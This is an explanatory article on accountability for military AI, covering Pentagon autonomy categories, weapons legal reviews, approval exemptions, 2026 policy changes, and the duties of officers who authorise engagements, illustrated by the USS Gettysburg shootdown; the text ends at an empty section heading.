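# Human control of military AI: accountability through responsible officers and courts

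## Military AI systems and the points at which people can control them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, recommend targets, guide munitions and, in some weapons, choose what to fire at. Human control over these systems depends partly on engineering, since nobody can stop a distant machine without a working off switch and radio link. It also depends on law and organisation. Someone, usually an officer, must have the authority to permit or stop the machine, and someone else, such as a superior, an investigator or a court, must be able to ask how the officer used that authority.

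The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a public-radio report on an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). In February 2026 the Pentagon had a public dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon wanted permission to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let them power fully autonomous weapons because it thought the models were too unreliable. Judging either position requires knowing what counts as an autonomous weapon, and people use the term for very different things.

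### Three kinds of system

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military software often does not apply to another, and that anyone who wants to regulate "military AI" should first name the type.

Automated defence systems detect and engage incoming threats such as missiles or drones while a person supervises or approves. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, counts it as fielded hardware in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, although a purchasing decision does not yet show use in combat. Lawmakers tend to treat defensive weapons more leniently than others. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill that three members of Congress introduced in July 2026,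 would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon but exempts missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The likely reasons are that a ship's crew facing twenty missiles at once cannot consider each in turn, and that defensive weapons mostly shoot at objects rather than people, though an aircraft may have a crew.

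A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the decision to a person. The Pentagon's main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which connects sensor feeds and algorithms to the staff who plan operations. An executive at Palantir, an American company, has called the system "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran. This is the vendor's own judgement, but it indicates that the system has been used in a war. Wood and colleagues trace such tools back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Current versions learn patterns from data, recognise tanks or aircraft in live sensor feeds and rank possible courses of action. The software does not fire weapons, but it may still greatly influence who dies, because the officer chooses from a list that the software compiled.

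An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. In February 2025, Russia deployed what Ukrainian intelligence described as such a weapon, the V2U, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. It can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator, even where jamming has cut off radio control. This description calls for some caution because it comes from Russia's enemy. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, which its manufacturer disputes. Israel's older Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, a comparatively easy task because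 a working radar broadcasts its own position.

### The Pentagon's categories and the "loop"

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how sophisticated the software is. Analysts usually describe these categories by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the standard version of this description.

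| Pentagon category | Who or what selects the target | What a person does once the weapon is active | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks an individual target or a specific group | Perhaps nothing more, as with a "fire and forget" missile | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watches, and can halt an engagement | Human on the loop |
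| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Nothing further | Human out of the loop |

The table simplifies the directive, which treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones. That makes sense because a gun that fires unless someone stops it has already selected its target. Bullfrog would belong in that subset if it picked out and shot at drones by itself, and among semi-autonomous weapons if a marine had to choose each drone. The semi-autonomous category is also broader than "in the loop" suggests, because an operator may select a discrete group of targets. For example, the operator could select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

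The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe that American policy does. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that the directive maintains this requirement. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 glossary does not define it either. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this to mean that a person can meet the requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A US government paper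 of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgement differs between, for example, a missile barrage at sea and a raid on a town. But the directive gives judges no measure for deciding whether an officer exercised enough judgement on a given day.

How an armed force chooses to use a weapon can matter as much as its design. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. An operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The drones are therefore semi-autonomous in use, but someone could order them to be used autonomously, and it ought to be possible to find out who gave that order.

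The definitions may change too. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had 90 days to do so, but no new text had become public by early December.

### Accountability, cause and blame

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. People often use the word for several other things too.

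Suppose a fault in recognition software causes an automated gun defending an air base to mistake a light aircraft for a drone and shoot it down, killing a civilian pilot. The officer who switched the gun to automatic fire that morning is accountable if a superior or a court can make her explain why, and can discipline or punish her if the explanation fails. If she has an excellent explanation, accountability has worked even though nobody is punished. Accountability in this sense is separate from causation, moral blame and state liability. Nobody can question or punish the software that caused the death, and the engineer who introduced the fault may have taken all reasonable care. Moral blame might belong to a manager who hid bad test results and whom no tribunal ever summons. The state may owe compensation and pay it from public funds without asking any individual to explain anything.

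The distinction bears on the claim that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", meaning that some of the harm they do cannot fairly be attributed to any person. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, makes a version of this claim in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026). He argues that opaque and adaptive software makes it very hard to prove that a developer or a commander intended the harm or was negligent. He adds that unpredictable behaviour is hard to attribute to a state, and that victims who sue face state immunity and secret evidence. These are serious problems for anyone seeking a conviction or damages, but they matter less for accountability in the wider sense, since an officer can explain a decision to deploy a weapon even when nobody foresaw the particular failure. Victims may not accept an explanation without a penalty, however.

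The official whom NOTUS quoted placed responsibility for lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command". That rules out blaming the software, but it does not specify which of the many people in the chain of command would be responsible.

### Why the rules of war bind people

A court would judge an attack by international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and may not use weapons that cannot distinguish these from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take precautions to protect civilians by verifying targets, choosing less harmful means where feasible and calling off an attack when circumstances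 change. Mako takes these principles from the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their first Additional Protocol of 1977. No binding treaty on autonomous weapons supplements them, and states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*.

All of these rules presuppose a human who applies them. Proportionality is the clearest example because it requires a comparison between civilian lives and military gain, which share no unit of measurement. A programmer can give a weapon a numerical limit on expected deaths, but then the programmer, or the commander who accepted the limit, has made the comparison in advance for cases neither has seen. A simpler reason is that a legal duty must fall on someone who can understand it, choose to break it and suffer for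 doing so, and a weapon can do none of these things.

The Pentagon's directive places the duty to follow the law of war on "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive's latest version drops the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The change has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

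A commander can still leave part of the work to a machine. Winter quotes the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who finds no rule of humanitarian law that necessarily excludes "a degree of reliance on machines". A sensor may well identify a tank more reliably than a tired soldier, but the commander needs grounds for trusting it in that particular place and against that particular enemy.

### One strike, from intelligence to trial

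Just Security describes a hypothetical attack that shows where people can intervene. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Suppose one drone then strikes a farm tractor and kills the family on it.

The first chance to prevent those deaths came long before the attack, when officials decided whether the brigade could have the swarm. Senior Pentagon officials must approve many autonomous weapons before the military releases them for operational use, and they can refuse. But software and battlefields change after an approval, so much depends on whether anyone keeps monitoring the weapons. KJZZ reports that in the GAO's audit, three of ten officials working on AI weapons and tools did not know whether continuous monitoring would follow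 deployment. The sample is tiny, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Even so, an official in charge of such a project should be able to answer for its monitoring.

On the day itself, decision-support software may have picked out the formation in the reconnaissance video. An intelligence officer can check that finding before passing it on. The July 2026 bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source during the law's first five years.

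The commander then authorises the attack. She decides which tanks the drones may strike, where they may search and for how long, and whether they must ask before firing. She also has to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, using information that is already 20 minutes old. A court could in principle take part at this stage, if the law required a judge's permission before an attack. That is conceivable when the target is a named individual whom an army has watched for weeks, but it is hard to see how a judge could keep up with moving tanks.

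Once the tanks have scattered, the attack remains semi-autonomous if the drones send images back and wait for an operator to select new targets. If the drones instead hunt for single tanks inside the search area, the connection between the commander's choice and the eventual target weakens, and Just Security considers it uncertain whether such a search should be permissible. If a weapon cannot complete its engagement as the commander intended, the directive requires it to break off or obtain further input from the operator. Courts cannot act during the engagement, but an operator watching the video might notice the tractor and halt the strike, unless jamming has cut the link.

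Afterwards, investigators have to establish what the commander knew, which settings she chose and what the drones recorded. The armed forces normally carry out these investigations themselves, which can lead to retraining, discipline or a referral to prosecutors. Without usable logs, investigators have to rely on people's memories. The directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit.

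Prosecutors may bring criminal charges, or the family's relatives may sue. A criminal court would examine one person's conduct and state of mind. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for unlawful strikes by drones that went on searching. A judgment cannot undo the strike, but it may make the next commander more careful about the search area.

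Unlike a judge, the commander and the operator can stop a drone within seconds. But they, and usually the military investigators who examine them, belong to the organisation whose conduct is in question. A civilian judge is independent of the brigade, but she needs evidence, argument and time, and may not hear the case until years after the tractor burned.

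## Approval before a system is fielded

The first chance to stop a bad weapon comes before soldiers receive it. At that stage, engineers can repeat tests as often as the budget allows, lawyers have weeks rather than seconds to review the weapon, and it has not yet killed anyone. But the engineers and lawyers must judge it without knowing where, when or against whom an officer will use it.

### The weapons review under Article 36

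A weapons review examines whether armed forces can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires every state that has joined the Protocol to conduct one. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers weapons bought abroad and new methods of warfare, so a new way of using an old weapon may need a review.

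The article lets each state choose its reviewers. They are usually lawyers in the defence ministry or the armed forces, as in Britain and Australia, and they consult engineers, doctors and the officers who will use the weapon. No international body checks their conclusions, and states need not publish them. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Pentagon's directives require similar reviews.

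A reviewer first checks whether a specific ban applies, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. She then asks whether the weapon would by its nature cause needless suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. For a new rifle, she can rely on firing tests and long experience with older rifles. If software picks the target, whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians depends partly on the software's error rates, such as how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank at dusk or when the enemy has draped branches over its tanks. As a lawyer, she needs test data to judge this, and she needs someone to tell her whether the test conditions resembled those of war.

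The reviewer may find the weapon lawful, unlawful, or lawful under certain conditions, and she may ask for more tests before deciding. Conditions are especially useful for autonomous weapons. For example, a reviewer could restrict a drone to the open sea or require an operator to approve each target near a town. She considers only the weapon's normal and expected use, since a rule against anything that a soldier could misuse would prohibit every rifle. She also cannot decide whether an attack that nobody has planned yet would be proportionate, so the commander has to judge that at the time.

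Reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. That gives them access to secret test results, but it may also make them less likely to reject a weapon outright. Outsiders cannot count the rejections because states seldom publish their reviews.

### Retrained software and new surroundings

Recognition software may change many times after its review, whereas a rifle stays much the same. Engineers retrain the software by showing it new examples and adjusting its internal settings. The new version may recognise a new type of tank but start to confuse buses with troop carriers. Engineers generally cannot find such an error by inspecting the settings, so they have to test the software again. Unchanged software can also become less reliable when conditions change. For example, a model trained on desert footage may perform poorly in snow.

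Article 36 does not specify how large a change makes a weapon "new". The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when an armed service modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and tests of any change made after the first round of operational testing. A modified autonomous weapon also needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. The directive does not define "substantially", but a Pentagon working group can advise the service on request.

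Suppose engineers retrain a drone's software every week because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. If each version needed a full review, crews would have to fly with outdated software, which might itself be dangerous. Without any reviews, the weapon could gradually become something nobody approved. A sensible compromise would be to approve a range of changes in advance, together with a fixed set of tests that every version must pass. The directive allows this, because only changes outside the scope of an earlier approval need a new one. However, it also allows officials to define that scope so broadly that no change would ever need new approval.

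### Testing and senior approval in the United States

The directive's testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers, including those that need no senior approval. Testers must check that the hardware and software work as designed, then try the weapon under realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and test the weapon's resistance to hacking. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more tests.

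The directive sets no maximum error rate. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum standards for risk and reliability, and the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Accepting some risk is reasonable up to a point, since only a weapon that never fired would be free of it. But testers could follow every rule in the directive and still disagree about whether wrongly striking one tractor in a thousand attacks is acceptable. The glossary also lists many possible causes of failure, from coding errors to decoys, which Human Rights Watch cited as recognition of the weaknesses of such weapons.

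Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
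| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Risk of failure | The design limits the likelihood and consequences of failures | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring of changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
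| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Formal development starts at a set milestone in the purchasing process for the largest programmes, and after a preliminary design review for others. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. An armed service therefore needs the second approval before taking a weapon to war, even if it calls the weapon a prototype.

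These approvals mean that each weapon can be traced to a few identifiable officials. If a drone later killed a family on a tractor, an investigator could ask those officials what test results they saw and why they found them sufficient. But the directive does not require them to publish their reasons, and the working group that supports them consists entirely of government employees and serving military personnel. CSIS called the review under the directive's 2012 version "incredibly rigorous", but the public has little means of checking this. Just Security interprets the current directive as implying that the United States does not now authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It knows of no report to the contrary, but the Pentagon has not directly confirmed this.

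For weapons that use AI, the officials must also verify that the weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. The GAO's audit suggests that project teams do not always get the help they need with this. Four of the ten officials surveyed said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, according to KJZZ. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The ten projects included surveillance and decision-support tools, so the answers do not show that senior officials approved a weapon that was not aligned with the principles.

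The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the four officials who take part in the review requests it. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver applies only to the senior review, so the service that wants the weapon must still follow the separate rules on testing and legal review.

### The exemption for defensive systems

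Many automated defence systems never go to the three officials for approval. The directive exempts a weapon that selects its own targets if it meets three conditions. An operator must supervise it and be able to halt an engagement. It must target materiel (equipment), not people. It must provide local defence for a base with people in it, or for a crewed ship or vehicle, against "time-critical" attacks, which leave no time for a slower response, or saturation attacks, which send more missiles or drones than the defenders can handle one at a time.

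The case for this exemption is fairly strong because a crew cannot consider each incoming drone individually, just as it cannot with missiles at sea. The defenders also know the area, and a defensive gun fires over a limited distance. But the exemption extends beyond guns on a base's perimeter to weapons that may be part of a network and located away from the base they defend.

A related exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it omits the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. The case for this exemption is weaker because a robot boat has no crew to save, so its owners could more easily accept the risk of losing it while an operator checked whether an approaching craft was a fishing boat. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against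 materiel, such as by jamming a drone's electronics.

All of these exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon. Purchasing rules must therefore require officials to document any decision to exempt a weapon, and commanders must get senior approval before using or modifying it in ways the exemption does not cover. An investigator could then find out whether the original classification was wrong or whether an officer later ignored its limits.

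The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, or software that is not part of a weapon. The software exclusion probably leaves out most decision-support systems, even though they may influence more attacks than any single autonomous weapon.

### Two systems taken through the procedure

A hypothetical example is a gun that shoots down drones at an air base where several hundred people work. Its radar and cameras find a drone, the software aims, and in automatic mode the gun fires unless the soldier watching the screen stops it. The programme office records that the gun is a supervised defence against drones and needs no senior approval. Engineers test it with single drones, swarms, birds, light aircraft and decoys. A lawyer reviews the results and might approve automatic fire only during an alert and only away from a civilian flight path. The service then trains the soldiers and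 fields the gun.

Fairly small changes could end the exemption. It would not apply if the base commander set the gun to fire at people climbing the fence, because people are not materiel. It also would not apply if she left the gun in automatic mode overnight with nobody watching. A single slow drone that photographs the base for an hour is a harder case. It is materiel, but it may not be carrying out a time-critical attack, and a soldier would have time to select it as a target. The safest interpretation is that the soldier should do so.

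A drone might search 400 square kilometres without a radio link and attack any enemy armoured vehicles it finds. "Armoured vehicles" is a type of target rather than a particular group, so the drone is not semi-autonomous. It also does not defend a base, and its warhead is lethal, so the senior officials must consider it twice.

Before development, the officials would ask how the commander limits the drone's search in space and time. Without a radio link, the drone cannot get further input from an operator, so its designers must make it abandon the attack safely if it cannot keep to those limits. They would also ask how the design protects tractors and buses. Before fielding, they would need test results. If the tests took place in open desert, the reviewing lawyer might limit the drone to areas that civilians had left. An army that later wanted to use it over farmland would probably have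 to seek both approvals again, because the intended surroundings would have changed substantially, though in a war it might ask for a waiver instead.

The manufacturer can avoid the senior review more simply by keeping the drone's radio link and having an operator select each vehicle before the drone attacks it. The drone then counts as semi-autonomous, provided that nobody intends it to work in an autonomous mode. Its hardware and most of its software could be identical to those of the autonomous version. A commander might need only a moment at a keyboard to switch off the drone's request for a target, but that change would require the approval of three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

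### What counts as an appropriate level of judgement

In both senior reviews, officials first consider whether the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. Critics can fairly object that the test risks being circular, because in practice the appropriate level is whatever the three officials accept. The standard also falls well short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV carried in June 2026.

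The American reply, also made in the government paper of 2018, is that the right level depends on context. The US mission to the United Nations had already called the vagueness deliberate in 2016. The relevant considerations listed in Just Security include the weapon's function, its surroundings, the time available and the ways it might fail. The two imaginary weapons support this view. Requiring consent to every shot would make the base gun useless in a mass attack, which is when the base needs it most. An officer's decision to switch on automatic fire may be enough judgement there, but one such decision seems much less adequate for a drone that may encounter a school bus two hours later and 20 kilometres away.

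But a standard that varies with context must still rule something out, and it is unclear what this one excludes. Law contains many vague standards, such as "reasonable care", and judges have made them usable by deciding cases and publishing their reasons. The Pentagon's reviews produce no public reasons for later officials or courts to follow. Replacing "appropriate judgment" with "meaningful control" would not solve this, since Just Security finds that phrase equally ambiguous. Published examples would help more. The directive's glossary already uses examples to show which groups of targets an operator may select, and it could do the same for human judgment.

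### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until about 3 September to update the directive and requires it to review the text every year after that. No revision appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. The Bloomberg story in NDTV revealed that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. The memorandum creates no rights that a court can enforce, so nobody could use it to sue the Pentagon for missing the deadline.

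The memorandum gives only general guidance on the revision. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for reliable, controllable AI that is rigorously tested. It contains no instruction to keep or abolish the senior review. Its passage on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations concerning free speech, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans, but does not cover the protection of foreign civilians. Crowell & Moring (2026), an American law firm, thinks the order could "herald a major change" in policy on autonomous weapons.

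Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, concluded that the 2023 update clarified the policy without changing it substantially. The Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to ease the development of autonomous weapons. Both could be right, because a contractor who knows what the reviewers want can satisfy them sooner, even if the policy is largely unchanged.

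The targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but contains none. The directive would be an obvious place to put them.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach its first level of readiness by October 2027. Officials plan to consult Congress about giving it powers to buy equipment, much as the army and navy do. The current directive assigns testing and legal reviews to the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command developed its own weapons, a revised directive would need to specify who must test them and submit them for approval.

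### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a separate memorandum that changes how the Pentagon approves counter-drone weapons. He issued a corrected version dated 5 November. The memorandum responds to a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

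ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the September version. Lawyers should complete their review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the paperwork continues. Each obstacle to approval must have a responsible owner and a deadline. If an authority does not answer within 30 days, the applicant must notify the defence secretary's office.

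*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the November version instructs senior officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The corrections were narrow. They removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal support, and completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes.

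Naming an official responsible for each obstacle helps accountability, because a base commander who has waited months for permission can find out who is holding it up. Delay can also kill people if an armed drone reaches the base before the gun does. But the terms put more pressure on officials to approve requests than to refuse them. An official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to a task force whose purpose is to get such weapons into use, and the terms include no similar duty for one who approves. The ten-day target is less drastic than it sounds, since the ten days start only once the lawyers have their information, though they may be reluctant to keep asking for more.

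The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, and it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to reproduce the Pentagon's announcement. The memorandum could still affect the imaginary base gun considerably. The gun is exempt from senior approval, so the main checks left apart from testing are its safety and legal reviews, which the memorandum speeds up. If the gun passed them at a remote desert base, a second base could use the results to get approval faster. If the second base were next to a civilian flying club, someone would have to decide whether the light aircraft overhead counted as a material change.

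## The officer who authorises and supervises an engagement

After a weapon has passed its reviews, someone still has to decide whether to use it in a given engagement. In the responsible-officer model, a named officer has the authority to permit, limit or stop the system's use and must answer for her decisions. The idea is much older than AI. Filler notes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the US Navy holds a captain responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she should have built a crew that could act responsibly without her. An officer who switches on a weapon that finds its own targets is in a similar position, since she has to make the important decisions before the weapon acts.

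### Who holds the authority to engage

An officer can authorise an attack only if a superior has given her that power. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO distributes this power. The alliance's governing council first decides which kinds of target its forces may consider. If staff know of a target in advance, they collect intelligence on it, check how reliable the intelligence is and assess whether the target is a lawful military objective. The joint force commander then approves a ranked list of targets, which serves as an order to the commands below. Before firing, the crew must still achieve "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a valid target. If a target turns up unexpectedly, an officer with "target engagement authority" approves the attack. The checks that staff would otherwise spread over several stages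 may then have to fit into one short decision.

Commanders delegate this authority because they cannot decide everything themselves. For example, a brigade commander might let battalion officers approve attacks on tanks in open country but reserve the decision on any attack near a town for herself. She remains answerable for her choice of officers and for the limits she gave them. Under the British military manual, which Sari cites, responsibility for precautions can extend from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, depending on whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. Several people may therefore have to explain different parts of the same attack, but an operator who had no real discretion should have little to explain. Filler describes a fear that fast software will turn commanders into "liability-bearing bottlenecks",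 people who carry the liability while software makes the decisions.

Authority also has to pass clearly from one officer to the next. If a base gun stays in automatic mode through a change of watch, the incoming officer should explicitly accept authority over it, along with its current limits. Otherwise an investigator may later find that each officer thought the other was in charge.

### What the officer must know, and the limits she sets

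The officer needs to know what the weapon recognises, where engineers tested it, how it tends to fail, which restrictions the legal reviewer imposed and whether anyone has retrained the software since, but she does not need to understand its code. Filler argues that commanders cannot lawfully or ethically use a system, however sophisticated, in surroundings where nobody can reliably understand how it will behave. If software trained in cities flags ordinary rural behaviour as hostile, he blames the person who relied on its certificate without considering the surroundings.

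The officer can then limit the area the weapon searches, how long it searches, what it may attack and how many times it may fire. Suppose a group of drones hunts for armoured vehicles over 400 square kilometres of farmland, with five tractors and vans per square kilometre. If the drones inspect all 2,000 and the software mistakes one in a thousand for an armoured vehicle, it will make two mistakes on average. Reducing the area to 40 square kilometres reduces the average to 0.2. A time limit also helps, because new vehicles keep arriving on the roads and the officer's information gets older. A limit on the number of shots is cruder, but it protects people even if the estimated error rate is badly wrong, because drones that may fire only twice cannot destroy 20 tractors.

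The type of target may matter most. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. Such targets are military "by nature", whereas a house becomes a military objective only through its use or purpose, for instance if soldiers fire from it. To classify the house, a sensor would have to interpret people's behaviour. In the same paper, the ICRC warns that limits on where armed forces use these weapons, and against what, are loosening. In August 2026 it recommended restricting autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature and banning any that target people directly.

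Some limits depend on orders rather than the weapon's design. The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb with target-recognition software, and in standard use the pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb. According to Sari, its manufacturer has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible future addition, and leaves it to the user's rules of engagement whether a bomb that cannot find its first target may attack something else. Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when its members may use force. Whoever writes that rule makes a large decision about autonomy, so the record should name them.

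The operator can usually halt an engagement fastest because he is watching the screen, while the officer and her superiors can withdraw the authorisation. The officer should tell the operator in advance whether he may stop the weapon without asking her. He should usually be allowed to in an attack on land, since the officer can often restart a halted attack but cannot undo a strike. But when the weapon is defending a ship against missiles, a mistaken halt could let a missile sink the ship.

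### What the legal adviser does

The first Additional Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The adviser tells the officer whether the proposed target and the expected civilian harm seem lawful, but she decides whether to approve the attack. If she rejects the advice, she should be able to explain why.

In NATO, legal advisers work with the staff who develop targets, well before anyone fires. This is probably when they can help most with autonomous weapons too, because a lawyer who helps define "armoured vehicle" or draw the search area influences every later strike. The lawyer can ask, for instance, whether the definition would include an armoured ambulance. A lawyer who joins only at the moment of firing may have time to spot an obvious problem but not to examine the evidence.

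### Approving each target

Under the strictest arrangement, the weapon fires only after the officer has consented to the specific target. She decides whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm is proportionate and whether to strike now. She can get these judgements badly wrong, and it is fair to hold her responsible for all three, based on what she knew or could reasonably have found out.

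In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. The jet's two crew members ejected and suffered minor injuries. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, which lets the crew monitor the airspace and also handles the ship's weapons (American Homefront Project, 2025). Within about a minute the cruiser fired at two friendly jets and targeted a third without firing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The missile aimed at the second jet passed just behind it.

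Investigators found the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", but added that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it, Task & Purpose reports. According to The Washington Times (2025), "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. The captain had lost his grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. Janes reports that the navy also blamed a lack of joint training with the carrier group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which suggests that nobody pressed the captain hard enough to reconsider.

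According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the first sign of trouble to reach the carrier's strike group came from its legal officer, who noticed the marking for a friendly aircraft on what the force had previously identified as a missile. That was at 11:25 p.m., the same minute in which the cruiser began firing. As a second person looking at the same screen, the legal officer saw something that others had missed, and this had little to do with law.

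The captain's decision was specific enough for investigators to judge, and they criticised it harshly. The consequences for him are less clear. Marine Corps Times reports that he was relieved in January 2025 and that officials declined to specify any other measures. The Washington Times notes that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not reveal whether the navy removed him for cause.

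### Ninety seconds to authorise a strike

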